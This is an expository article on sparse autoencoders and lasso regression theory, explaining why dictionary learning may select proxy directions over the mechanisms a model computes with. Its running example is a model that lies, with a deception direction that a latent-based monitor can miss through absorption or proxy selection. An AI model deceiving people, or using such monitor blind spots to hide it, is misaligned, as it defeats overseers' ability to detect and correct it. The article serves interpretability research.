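# Why sparse dictionary learning may select proxies instead of mechanisms

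## What does a sparse autoencoder look for, and what would count as a proxy?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts a person can name. The method descends from sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed in the 1990s for images and other signals. An SAE learns a large set of directions, called the dictionary, and describes each internal state as a sum of a few of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, often interpret these directions as the parts the model computes with. Training does not test this interpretation, so an SAE can learn a direction merely because it often occurs alongside a part the model computes with.

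### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long. This vector is the activation, written x. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, researchers often take x from the residual stream, a running sum that each layer takes as input and adds its output to.

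Researchers usually explain how such a vector holds a concept with the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that, if the hypothesis holds, the projection of x onto the direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to x shifts the model's behaviour to match. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A feature is a property that the network itself represents. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Simple classifiers and steering experiments support it for many concepts, but researchers have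 also found representations that no single direction captures.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks get round the limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The price is interference. Suppose feature j has the unit-length direction wⱼ and the strength sⱼ, so that x is the sum of all the sⱼwⱼ. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes out what comes back when one reads feature i by projecting x onto its direction:

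⟨wᵢ, x⟩ = sᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ sⱼ

The sum runs over all the other features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example with five feature directions evenly spaced around a circle in a plane. Neighbours have an inner product of 0.31 and non-neighbours one of −0.81. If one feature is active alone at strength 1, it reads as 1, but each inactive neighbour also reads as 0.31. If two neighbours are active at strength 1, each reads as 1.31. If all five are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at a time, which is why sparsity matters in what follows. Even when the activation is a sum of feature directions, a linear readout may fail to recover each feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats this problem formally.

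Researchers disagree about how much superposition real models contain. They turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things at once. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its early evidence, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons of the MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that transform each token's vector separately, are as sparse a basis as SAEs. This evidence weakens the case for SAEs inside those blocks. It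 bears less directly on the residual stream, which has no neurons to interpret because no operation singles out its individual coordinates.

### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns x into a code z, a long list with one value per latent, most of them zero:

z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinearity. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

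x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of the matrix D is one dictionary direction, and the value of its latent sets how much of that direction goes into the sum. Much of the literature also calls the latents "features", but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso distinguish the two terms because a latent may not capture a feature of the network, and whether it does is the question here.

Designs differ mainly in the nonlinearity σ. If four latents have the values 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −1.1 before σ is applied, ReLU sets the negative value to zero and keeps the other three. TopK keeps only the k largest values, so with k = 1 it keeps only 2.0. JumpReLU has a learned threshold for each latent; with all thresholds at 0.5, it keeps 2.0 and 0.9 unchanged. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others.

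For a ReLU encoder, training minimises this quantity, averaged over many tokens:

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The squared error falls as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. The penalty is the sum of the latent values, and λ sets its strength. Counting the active latents would be a more natural penalty, but a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Designers usually hold the columns of D at unit length. Otherwise training could shrink all the latent values and stretch the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. Many papers leave out the ½, which doubles the λ they report.

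In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's production models. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Their sparsity coefficient of 5 is equivalent to λ = 2.5 when the squared error is multiplied by ½.

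As a side effect, the penalty shrinks the latents' values. If an activation is s times a single dictionary direction, the loss is lowest when the latent's value is s − λ, not s. For example, if s = 3 and λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at 2.5. TopK avoids this shrinkage because it limits how many latents are active without penalising their size. Barez and colleagues report that the plain penalised SAE now serves mainly as a baseline, and that JumpReLU and TopK are the usual choices for models of one to ten billion parameters. Mathematical results about the penalty therefore don't automatically apply to current SAEs.

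Sparse autoencoders of every design have the same training objective. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out that this objective covers only one layer's activations, not the computations that produce or use them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the related point that dictionary learning splits up the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms but doesn't describe the mechanisms themselves.

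### A running example

Suppose a model sometimes gives a false answer even though it represents the true one. A direction m drives these deceptive answers: later layers use m, and when a researcher removes it from the activations, the model answers truthfully. We call m the mechanism direction. The deceptive answers also usually contain reassuring language, such as "to be perfectly honest", which is encoded by another direction, p. Removing p changes the wording, but the answer is still false, so we call p a proxy direction.

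A single direction m is the easy case, because real deception may not be confined to one direction. Barez and colleagues likewise point out that finding one direction that steers a model towards refusing does not show that the model represents refusal only with that direction.

The example is close to what people want from SAEs. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, and showed that manipulating these latents changes the model's output. They also warned against inferring much from the mere existence of such latents, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A latent for p could look quite convincing when judged by the texts that activate it most.

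### Four ways to end up with p

Because a dictionary is finite, it may have a latent for p but none for m. Templeton and colleagues found that how often a concept occurs is systematically related to how large a dictionary must be to resolve it. If the training text contains plenty of reassuring language but few deliberate lies, a modest dictionary may have a latent only for the language. Someone looking for deception will then find the latent for reassuring language, because the dictionary has none for lying.

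A single latent can also mix m and p. If m and p are perpendicular and the latent's direction lies halfway between them, its cosine similarity with each is 0.71. The latent responds to honest reassurance as well as to lies, and steering with it changes both the answer and the phrasing. Feature hedging can cause this mixing when an SAE has too few latents or too low an L0 (the average number of latents active per token).

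The dictionary may also have a latent for m that activates on most deceptive answers but not all. On the others, a narrower latent, say for lies about money, may include m's direction and activate instead, a failure called feature absorption. A monitor that tracks only the general latent would then miss every lie about money. Barez and colleagues give a spelling example in which a latent for "starts with S" does not activate on the word "short" because a latent for that word does.

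Finally, the dictionary may contain both directions, and the researcher may pick the wrong one. Researchers often search by contrast. They collect deceptive and honest answers, then rank latents by how well they tell the two apart. Suppose there are 1,000 of each. The reassuring wording appears in 950 of the deceptive answers and 50 of the honest ones, so the latent for p sorts 95% of the answers correctly. The latent for m never activates on an honest answer but misses 150 of the deceptive ones, so it scores 92.5% and ranks below p. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes how a latent chosen by contrast can separate reasoning from other text while tracking only a cue in the wording.

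### Two selectors

The training objective determines which directions the dictionary contains and when their latents activate, so a missing m, a mixed latent and a silent latent are all failures of training. The person who searches the finished dictionary chooses which latent to call "deception", and picking p when m is available is that person's mistake. This mistake is the easiest of the four failures to fix, because a better test on the same dictionary can correct it, but more careful searching can't find a latent for m if training never produced one.

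A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reach a low loss without learning the right features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "proxy gaming". Several different sparse decompositions can reach similar values of the objective, so a good value does not identify the right one. Choosing by reconstruction error can even favour an incorrect dictionary over the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this in a toy model with 50 known features, 11 of them active on average. They trained an SAE with an L0 of only 5, and it mixed features together but reached a squared error of 2.73. An SAE that they constructed from the true features, under the same limit, had an error of 4.88.

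The usual evidence about a latent is how well a written description predicts when it activates. But Joshi and colleagues note that such descriptions can score highly even on random structure. A good description of when a latent is active also does not show what the network does with it.

### Two meanings of "causally relevant"

From here on, a direction is "causally relevant" if later layers use it to produce the behaviour, unless otherwise noted. People sometimes also use the phrase for a latent that tracks a cause in the text. For example, suppose the prompt tells the model to hide a fault in a product, and the model gives a false answer. The instruction is a cause of that answer, so a latent that activates on the instruction is causally relevant in this looser sense. But the instruction leaves many traces in the activations, and later layers may use only some of them, so the latent may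 not be causally relevant in the stricter sense.

This choice means that if the model itself relied on the reassuring wording, so that removing p made its answers true, then p would be the mechanism, even if it looked superficial to a person. A direction can also track something deep in the text and still be a proxy, because whether it is a proxy depends on its place in the network's computation.

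Joshi and colleagues sort the evidence in a similar way. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If changing the activations changes refusals, the activations have an effect under the conditions tested, but other mechanisms may also be involved. Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They graded claims by the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates", so the figure reflects loose wording more than false findings.

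### When does rebuilding activations lead to m?

The loss contains no term for any of this, so the fact that m decides whether the answer is true does not affect the calculation. Suppose m and p are perpendicular and λ is 0.5. Adding a latent for a direction that is present with strength s lowers the loss on that token by ½(s − λ)² if s is larger than λ, and by nothing otherwise. If p has strength 3 and m has strength 1, the reduction is 3.125 for p and 0.125 for m, a ratio of 25 to 1 before accounting for how often each occurs.

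So an SAE can find m only to the extent that m has its own effect on the activations, strong and frequent enough to justify a latent. There must also be cases where m and p don't occur together. Zhao notes that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. An SAE has a better chance of separating deception from wording that usually, but not always, accompanies it. Whether it will do so is much harder to predict. Statisticians have studied a closely related problem with the lasso, a form of linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The lasso sometimes keeps the variables that matter and sometimes keeps their correlated stand-ins.

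## When does the lasso select the true variables?

The lasso solves an easier problem than an SAE does, because the analyst supplies the candidate variables and a target to predict, and the lasso only selects which candidates to keep. It can still keep a proxy no matter how much data it has, and statisticians have worked out fairly exactly when this happens.

### The lasso

Linear regression predicts a response y as a weighted sum of predictors x₁, x₂ and so on. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights, or coefficients, that make the squared error smallest. In a real sample it gives every predictor a nonzero coefficient, including the irrelevant ones. An analyst can instead search for the best subset of predictors, but small changes in the data can change the chosen subset a great deal. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed a method between the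 two. In the convention used here, the lasso chooses coefficients b that minimise

½ × average of (y − Σ xⱼbⱼ)² + λ Σ |bⱼ|

This has the same form as the SAE's loss, with coefficients in place of latent values.

The penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero because it rises by λ for each unit a coefficient moves away from zero. The move also reduces the error, at first at a rate equal to the covariance between that predictor and the residual, the part of y that the current coefficients leave unexplained. If the covariance is smaller than λ in absolute value, the penalty rises faster than the error falls, and the coefficient stays at zero. Ridge regression, an older method, penalises the squares of the coefficients. A square barely increases near zero, so ridge regression shrinks coefficients but rarely removes any.

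### Selecting and estimating

Suppose y is a weighted sum of a few of the predictors, plus independent noise. The true variables are the ones with nonzero coefficients in that sum, and the rest are irrelevant. A method has selection consistency if the probability that it picks exactly the true variables approaches 1 as the number of observations grows. Estimation consistency only requires the estimated coefficients to approach the true ones.

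Accurate coefficient estimates and correct variable selection do not imply each other. If the true coefficients are (2, 3, 0), then (2.001, 2.999, 0.001) is an excellent estimate but selects one variable too many, while (1, 1, 0) is a poor estimate that selects the right ones. A "true" variable in this sense need not cause y, since regression coefficients have a causal meaning only under further assumptions. In the constructed examples below, the true variables do generate y, so they can stand for causes.

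Three papers published in 2006 gave essentially the same condition for the lasso to select the true variables. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006), which studies networks of dependence between variables, calls it neighbourhood stability. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) calls it the irrepresentable condition, the name now commonly used, and proves that it is sufficient and almost necessary. *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) independently derives its necessity.

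### Deriving the condition

Scale every predictor to mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the data are unlimited, so that sampling error disappears. Let Σ be the matrix of correlations between the predictors, β the true coefficients and b the lasso's coefficients. The noise is uncorrelated with the predictors, so the covariance of predictor j with the residual is entry j of Σ(β − b). The cost argument above then gives two rules that the lasso's solution must satisfy:

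- If bⱼ is not zero, the covariance of xⱼ with the residual is λ times the sign of bⱼ.
- If bⱼ is zero, that covariance lies between −λ and λ.

Now assume that the lasso has selected correctly, and check whether this leads to a contradiction. Let S be the set of true variables and s the list of their signs (+1 or −1). The first rule, applied to the variables in S, is

Σ_SS (β_S − b_S) = λs, so b_S = β_S − λ Σ_SS⁻¹ s

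where Σ_SS holds the correlations among the true variables. The lasso's coefficients therefore differ from the true ones by an amount proportional to λ. Because of this shrinkage, the residual still contains a little of the true variables, and an irrelevant variable that correlates with them will correlate with this leftover too. For an irrelevant variable j, the covariance with the residual is

Σ_jS (β_S − b_S) = λ Σ_jS Σ_SS⁻¹ s

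By the second rule this can be at most λ in absolute value. Dividing by λ leaves

|Σ_jS Σ_SS⁻¹ s| ≤ 1

If the left side is above 1 for any irrelevant variable, the assumption leads to a contradiction, so no positive λ gives the right selection. If it is exactly 1, even the slightest sampling noise can make the lasso select that variable. The irrepresentable condition therefore requires the value to stay below 1 for every irrelevant variable.

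The entries of Σ_jS Σ_SS⁻¹ are the coefficients from a regression of the irrelevant variable on the true ones. The condition multiplies each entry by the sign of the corresponding true coefficient and requires the sum to be less than 1 in absolute value. It depends on the signs of the true coefficients, but not on their sizes, λ, or the amount of noise.

### One cause with one proxy

For a single true variable x₁ and a proxy that has correlation r with it, the condition reduces to |r| < 1, so in the limit of unlimited data the lasso leaves out any proxy that is not a perfect copy.

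For example, let the true coefficient be 2, r be 0.95 and λ be 0.5. The lasso shrinks the coefficient of x₁ to 1.5, which leaves 0.5x₁ in the residual. The proxy's covariance with the residual is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, just under the 0.5 it would need to enter the model. The lasso excludes the proxy at every λ, because a unit of the proxy replaces only 0.95 units of x₁ but incurs the same penalty. Zhao and Yu proved that when there is a single true variable, the lasso excludes any number of irrelevant ones, provided their correlations with it stay bounded away from 1.

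Pairwise correlation is a poor guide to whether the lasso will select a proxy, because high correlations can be harmless even with several true variables. Suppose every pair of predictors has a correlation of 0.9, and two of the predictors are true, both with positive coefficients. For each irrelevant predictor, the condition's value is 1.8/1.9, or about 0.95, which is below 1, so the lasso still selects correctly in the limit.

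### One proxy with two causes

The danger comes from a proxy that several causes predict together. Zhao and Yu built the smallest example. Let x₁, x₂ and e be independent with variance 1, and let

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

The variance of x₃ is 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1, and its correlation with each cause is ⅔. The response is y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, so the true coefficients are (2, 3, 0). Since x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, the condition's value for x₃ is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, which exceeds 1, so the condition fails.

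We can use the rules above to compute what the lasso does as λ falls from a high value. The covariances with y are 2 for x₁, 3 for x₂ and 2 × ⅔ + 3 × ⅔ = 10/3 for x₃. The proxy x₃ has the largest covariance, so it enters first, at λ = 10/3, and its coefficient is 10/3 − λ until the next variable enters. That variable is x₂, which enters when its covariance with the residual, 3 − ⅔(10/3 − λ), equals λ, at λ = 7/3. Repeating the calculation with x₂ and x₃ active shows that x₁ enters at λ = ⅔.

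| Penalty strength λ | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Coefficient of x₃ (proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 10/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7/3 to 10/3 | 0 | 0 | 10/3 − λ |
| 2/3 to 7/3 | 0 | (7 − 3λ)/5 | (12 − 3λ)/5 |
| 0 to 2/3 | 2 − 3λ | 3 − 3λ | 3λ |

We can check the last row at λ = 0.1, where the coefficients are (1.7, 2.7, 0.3). Apart from noise, the residual is 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂ − 0.3x₃, which simplifies to 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 0.1e. Its covariance with each of the three predictors is 0.1, as the first rule requires.

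No row of the table contains the correct selection, x₁ and x₂ without x₃, because using x₃ reduces the penalty. One unit of x₃ supplies ⅔ of a unit each of x₁ and x₂, so a coefficient of 1 on x₃ replaces coefficients that total 4/3. It also adds a little of the irrelevant e, but the resulting error grows with the square of the amount of x₃, so replacing a small enough part of x₁ and x₂ with x₃ always lowers the loss. At λ = 0.1, the best solution that uses only the true variables is (1.9, 2.9, 0), with a loss of 0.490 before noise, compared with 0.485 for the solution that includes x₃.

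More data does not help, because the failure comes from the true correlations, not from errors in estimating them. Zhao and Yu ran the example with 1,000 observations, and x₃ entered first and never left. Analysts usually lower λ as their data grow, which shrinks the proxy's coefficient, since it equals 3λ. The estimates approach (2, 3, 0), but the proxy's coefficient is not zero at any positive λ. At λ = 0 the lasso becomes ordinary least squares, which keeps every variable in a noisy sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved more generally that when the condition's value is above 1, and λ shrinks at the rates that would otherwise give correct selection, the probability of excluding every irrelevant variable goes to zero.

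This can happen directly in work on language models. Suppose a researcher fits a lasso to latent values to predict how false an answer is. The model's intention to mislead and its habit of agreeing with the user both lead to false answers and reassuring wording. The latent for the wording then corresponds to x₃, and the lasso may select it before either cause.

### Flipping one sign

If the first true coefficient changes from 2 to −2 and the predictors stay the same, the condition's value becomes |−⅔ + ⅔| = 0, and the lasso selects correctly. The variable x₂ enters at λ = 3 and x₁ at λ = 2. Below λ = 2, the residual is −λx₁ + λx₂ plus noise, and x₃ has no covariance with it because the contributions from x₁ and x₂ cancel. The proxy is useful only when the causes affect y in the same direction as they affect the proxy.

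Correlations between the predictors therefore aren't enough to determine whether the condition holds. An analyst who doesn't know the signs of the true coefficients has to require the condition for every combination of signs. This means that when each irrelevant variable is regressed on the true ones, the absolute values of the coefficients must sum to less than 1. Even this version is hard to check in practice because it depends on which variables are true, which is what the analyst wants to find out.

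Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that the condition always holds when a certain graph has no cycles. The graph connects two variables if they remain correlated after accounting for all the others. With one cause, the graph is a chain from y to x₁ to the proxy, so the condition holds. With two causes, the graph has a cycle from y through x₁ to the proxy and back through x₂, so the condition can fail, though it doesn't always, as the flipped sign shows.

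### How often does the condition hold?

As the number of causes grows, the correlations needed for the lasso to fail become very small. *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2013) analyses a proxy that has the same correlation with each of several independent causes, all with positive coefficients. The condition's value is the number of causes times that correlation. With 25 causes, a correlation above 0.04 with each pushes the value above 1, which is enough to bring the proxy in, yet correlations that small would not stand out in a table.

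Zhao and Yu showed that the condition is guaranteed to hold if every correlation between predictors is safely below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the number of true variables. Few datasets can meet this requirement. The limit is ⅓ for two true variables and about 0.02 for 25.

They also drew 1,000 random correlation matrices of each size and counted how many met the condition. When one variable in eight was true, the share was 100% for 8 variables, 83.1% for 32 and 19.5% for 256. When one in four was true, it fell from 72.7% for 8 variables to 0% for 256. Real predictors do not have random correlations, so these figures can't be applied to any particular dataset, but they suggest that a large problem won't meet the condition by chance unless very few variables are true.

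In another simulation, Zhao and Yu tested how well the condition predicts the lasso's selections in finite samples. They generated 100 designs with 32 variables, 5 of them true, and ran the lasso 1,000 times on each with 100 observations. When a design's value was below about 0.8, nearly every run selected exactly the true variables at some λ. When it was above about 1.3, almost no run did so at any λ. As the value increased, the success rate fell most steeply around 1, the theoretical boundary.

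Javanmard and Montanari tested the lasso on real data about violent crime in 1,994 American communities. They fitted ordinary least squares to all the communities and treated the variables with the 13 largest of the 106 coefficients as the true ones. They then fitted the lasso to a random sample of 85 communities. At one penalty strength it selected 4 of the 13 true variables and 4 false ones, and at a weaker penalty it selected 10 true variables and 8 false ones. Some of these errors come from the small sample and not from a failure of the irrepresentable condition, and the "true" variables were themselves chosen by a regression on correlated social statistics. Still, an analyst would have to choose between missing true variables and admitting false ones.

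### How strong must the signal be, and how much data is enough?

The derivation assumed that the true coefficients survive the shrinkage. A true variable stays in only if its coefficient is larger than λ times its entry in Σ_SS⁻¹ s, or larger than λ when the true variables are uncorrelated. Noise limits how far λ can be lowered to keep weak variables in. In a sample of n observations, every irrelevant variable has an accidental covariance with the noise, typically about σ/√n, where σ is the noise's standard deviation. With d candidates, the largest of these covariances is about σ√(2 log d / n), where log is the natural logarithm, and λ has to be large enough to keep that variable out.

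Suppose there are 10,000 independent candidates, 2,000 observations and noise with σ = 1. The largest accidental covariance is then about 0.1, so λ must be at least about 0.1, and the lasso will tend to miss true variables with coefficients below that. This limit comes mainly from the noise and the sample size rather than from the lasso. Javanmard and Montanari note that no method can reliably detect coefficients much smaller than σ/√n, so another method could at best remove the logarithmic factor.

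Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out how many observations the lasso needs when the signal is strong enough. For independent Gaussian predictors, k of them true, the threshold is

n ≈ 2k log(d − k) + k + 1

As the problem grows, the probability of correct selection goes to 1 if n is above this threshold by any fixed proportion, and to 0 if n is below it by any fixed proportion. The formula gives about 195 observations for finding 10 true variables among 10,000, and about 287 for finding 10 among a million. Extra irrelevant candidates raise the requirement only slightly because their number enters through a logarithm, whereas finding 100 true variables among 10,000 would require about 1,940 observations. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 candidates, the success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 around the predicted point,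 and more steeply for the larger problems.

With correlated predictors, Wainwright gives only lower and upper bounds on the threshold. The upper bound is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the gap between 1 and the largest value the condition takes over all possible signs. A gap of 0.05, as in the example of a single proxy with r = 0.95, makes this factor 400, compared with 1 for uncorrelated predictors. So a proxy that is harmless with unlimited data can still be a serious problem in a real sample, especially if it nearly duplicates the cause. If the condition fails, as with x₃, no such threshold exists.

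### Why good prediction doesn't show correct selection

In the three-variable example, the proxy is the best single predictor. Apart from noise, the variance of y is 2² + 3² = 13. On its own, x₃ explains 85% of it, compared with 69% for x₂ and 31% for x₁. An exhaustive search for the best one-variable model would also choose x₃, so the lasso's penalty does not cause that choice. But the penalty does prevent the lasso from ever reaching the best two-variable model, which is the true one.

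Testing on new data would not reveal the mistake either. At λ = 0.1 the lasso selects the proxy, but its mean squared prediction error is only 0.03 above the noise variance of 1, which is the error the true coefficients would give. This excess error is 3λ², so it shrinks as λ falls, while the selection stays wrong.

Choosing λ by how well the model predicts can make the lasso select the wrong variables even when the irrepresentable condition holds. Meinshausen and Bühlmann considered a case in which only one predictor is related to the response and the others are independent noise, so none of them can act as a proxy. Yet as the number of variables grows, the lasso with the λ that gives the best predictions selects a wrong set with probability approaching 1. The best predictions require little shrinkage of the one true coefficient, and a λ that small also gives some noise variables nonzero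 coefficients. Analysts commonly choose λ by cross-validation, which estimates this prediction-optimal value.

Other guarantees for the lasso have the same limitation. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) proves that the lasso's coefficients can approach the true ones even when the irrepresentable condition fails. In *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery*, the journal version of the threshold work, Wainwright (2009) likewise warns that results about stable estimates or low prediction error do not guarantee that the lasso finds the right variables.

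The lasso tends to keep the true variables along with false ones, as in the last row of the table. The review *Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008) therefore recommends using it as a filter before a second selection step. Javanmard and Montanari analysed one such step, which refits the selected variables by ordinary least squares and keeps those with the largest coefficients. In their example with 25 causes, this works for correlations up to nearly 0.2, compared with 0.04 for the lasso alone, but the analyst has to know how many true variables there are.

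Zou's adaptive lasso changes the penalty instead. It first fits ordinary least squares, then penalises each coefficient in inverse proportion to the size of its first estimate. If the first estimates in the three-variable example are 2, 3 and 0.01, the weights are 0.5, 0.33 and 100. Each unit of the proxy still replaces ⅔ of a unit of each cause, but this now reduces the penalty on the causes by only about 0.56 and adds 100 for the proxy, so the proxy stays out. Zou proved that this method selects the true variables in the limit of large samples when the number of predictors is fixed. Both repairs work because x₁ and x₂ are among the candidates and are measured exactly, so x₃ adds nothing useful to a least-squares fit that includes them.

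## What goes wrong when the cause is noisy, missing or nearly duplicated?

The irrepresentable condition describes the favourable case of unlimited data and exact measurements of every cause. Real data usually fail to meet at least one of these requirements. A better method can fix some of the resulting errors. In other cases, the proxy becomes one of the variables a correct method should select, and no choice of penalty will remove it.

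### Near-duplicates

Suppose two predictors are identical and the lasso gives them a total coefficient of 1.5. The splits (1.5, 0), (0, 1.5) and (0.75, 0.75) all give the same predictions and have the same penalty, so the lasso has no unique solution. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves this for identical predictors in general.

If the predictors are nearly identical, which one enters first can depend on chance. Suppose y is x₁ plus noise of variance 1, and a proxy has a sample correlation of 0.99 with x₁. The covariance of x₁ with y is on average only 0.01 larger than the proxy's. With 100 observations, the noise gives this difference a standard deviation of 0.014, so the proxy enters first in about 24% of samples. With 1,000 observations, it enters first in about 1%.

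Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a related result for a cause Z that the analyst never observes. The lasso can choose from two equally good noisy copies of Z and a weaker variable that also affects y. As the data grow and the copies become more accurate, it selects one of the copies, each with probability about one half, and then the weaker variable. The proof covers only a narrow range of strengths for Z, but statisticians had already reported the same pattern for years.

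Near-duplicates can also arise by chance. Among 1,000 independent variables with 50 observations each, a given variable typically has a sample correlation of about 0.45 with its closest match. Fan and Lv (2009) warn in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* that a few such variables, even if unrelated to the response, can together replace a true predictor.

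Zou and Hastie's remedy, the elastic net, adds a second penalty of ½λ₂ Σ bⱼ² to the lasso's. This penalty is smaller when predictors share weight evenly. For a total weight of 1.5, the sum of squares is 2.25 if one predictor carries it all and 1.125 if two share it equally. Identical predictors therefore get identical coefficients, and highly correlated ones get similar coefficients. In one of Zou and Hastie's simulations, 15 of 40 predictors affected the outcome, in three groups of five near-copies. The lasso typically selected 11 variables, while the elastic net selected 16 and had a prediction error about a quarter lower.

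Keeping whole groups was correct in that simulation because all five members of each group had the same true coefficient, but it is a mistake when a group consists of a cause and its proxy. In the earlier example, with a true coefficient of 2, a proxy with r = 0.95, and λ = 0.5, the lasso excludes the proxy. The elastic net includes it for any λ₂ above about 0.02, and with λ₂ = 0.5 it gives the cause a coefficient of 0.68 and the proxy 0.50. The elastic net makes it easier to see that a group matters, but it doesn't identify which member is the cause.

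### A cause recorded with noise

Suppose the outcome y equals m exactly and has a variance of 1, but the analyst has only a noisy record of m. If the noise also has variance 1, the record's correlation with y is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A proxy p, measured exactly, has a correlation of 0.8 with m. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues, 2008) explains that the first variable to enter the lasso is the one most correlated with the outcome. So p enters first, at λ = 0.8, and the record of m follows at λ = 0.59.

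Lowering the penalty doesn't correct this. Even at λ = 0, with unlimited data and both predictors scaled to variance 1, the coefficients are 0.59 for p and 0.37 for the record of m. The proxy is statistically a "true" variable because it contains information about m that the noisy record lacks, so a method with selection consistency has to select it.

The adaptive lasso makes the problem worse here because its penalty weights, computed from these least-squares coefficients, are 1.7 for p and 2.7 for the record of m. Zou's guarantee requires a first estimate that approaches the true coefficients, and ordinary least squares approaches the wrong ones when the cause is measured with noise.

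The lasso also selects the proxy when the errors are smaller. With a noise variance of only 0.25, the record of m has a correlation of 0.89 with y and enters first, but p still enters at λ = 0.56. *MEBoost* (2017) summarises theoretical work with a similar finding, that measurement error distorts the lasso's selection of irrelevant variables more than its selection of relevant ones.

An analyst who knows the variance of the noise can correct for it. The record of m has a variance of 2, and subtracting the noise variance of 1 leaves the variance of m itself. The covariances need no change because the noise is unrelated to y and p. Least squares with the corrected numbers gives m a coefficient of 1 and p a coefficient of 0. *Measurement Error in Lasso* (2012) found that a corrected lasso selected fewer false variables than the standard version and about as many true ones.

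This remedy is hard to apply to a language model. A latent that misses some lies and activates on some honest answers is a noisy measure of m, while the latent for reassuring wording may be nearly exact. Regressing falsehood on the two latents would then give more weight to the wording latent, and a researcher can't correct for the error in the first latent without an independent measurement of m.

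### A cause missing from the candidates

In the three-variable example, y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, and x₃ is the proxy. If the analyst has not measured x₁, least squares gives x₂ a coefficient of 1.4 and x₃ one of 2.4.

Omitting x₁ changes each remaining coefficient by x₁'s coefficient times that variable's weight in the best linear prediction of x₁. Here that prediction is −0.8x₂ + 1.2x₃. Multiplying the weights by x₁'s coefficient of 2 gives −1.6 and 2.4, and adding these to the original coefficients of 3 and 0 gives 1.4 for x₂ and 2.4 for x₃. So the omission also distorts the coefficient of x₂, which is a real cause. If the coefficient of x₁ had been 4, the coefficient of x₂ would have been −0.2, which has the wrong sign.

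This is hard to detect from the fit, since x₂ and x₃ still explain 94% of the variance that the two causes produce. Faletto and Bien worked out when a noisy copy of a missing cause is a better single predictor than an observed cause. If the missing cause has a coefficient of 2 and the observed one a coefficient of 1, the copy predicts better whenever its correlation with the missing cause is above 0.5. The proxy is then the right choice for someone who only wants predictions.

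A missing cause is easier to handle if it affects many of the candidates. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (Fan, Ke and Wang, 2016) presents a method for predictors that are correlated because a few hidden factors influence most of them. The method estimates the factors by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the predictors vary most. It then splits each predictor into the part that the factors explain and a remainder, and fits a regression on the factors and remainders that penalises only the coefficients of the remainders.

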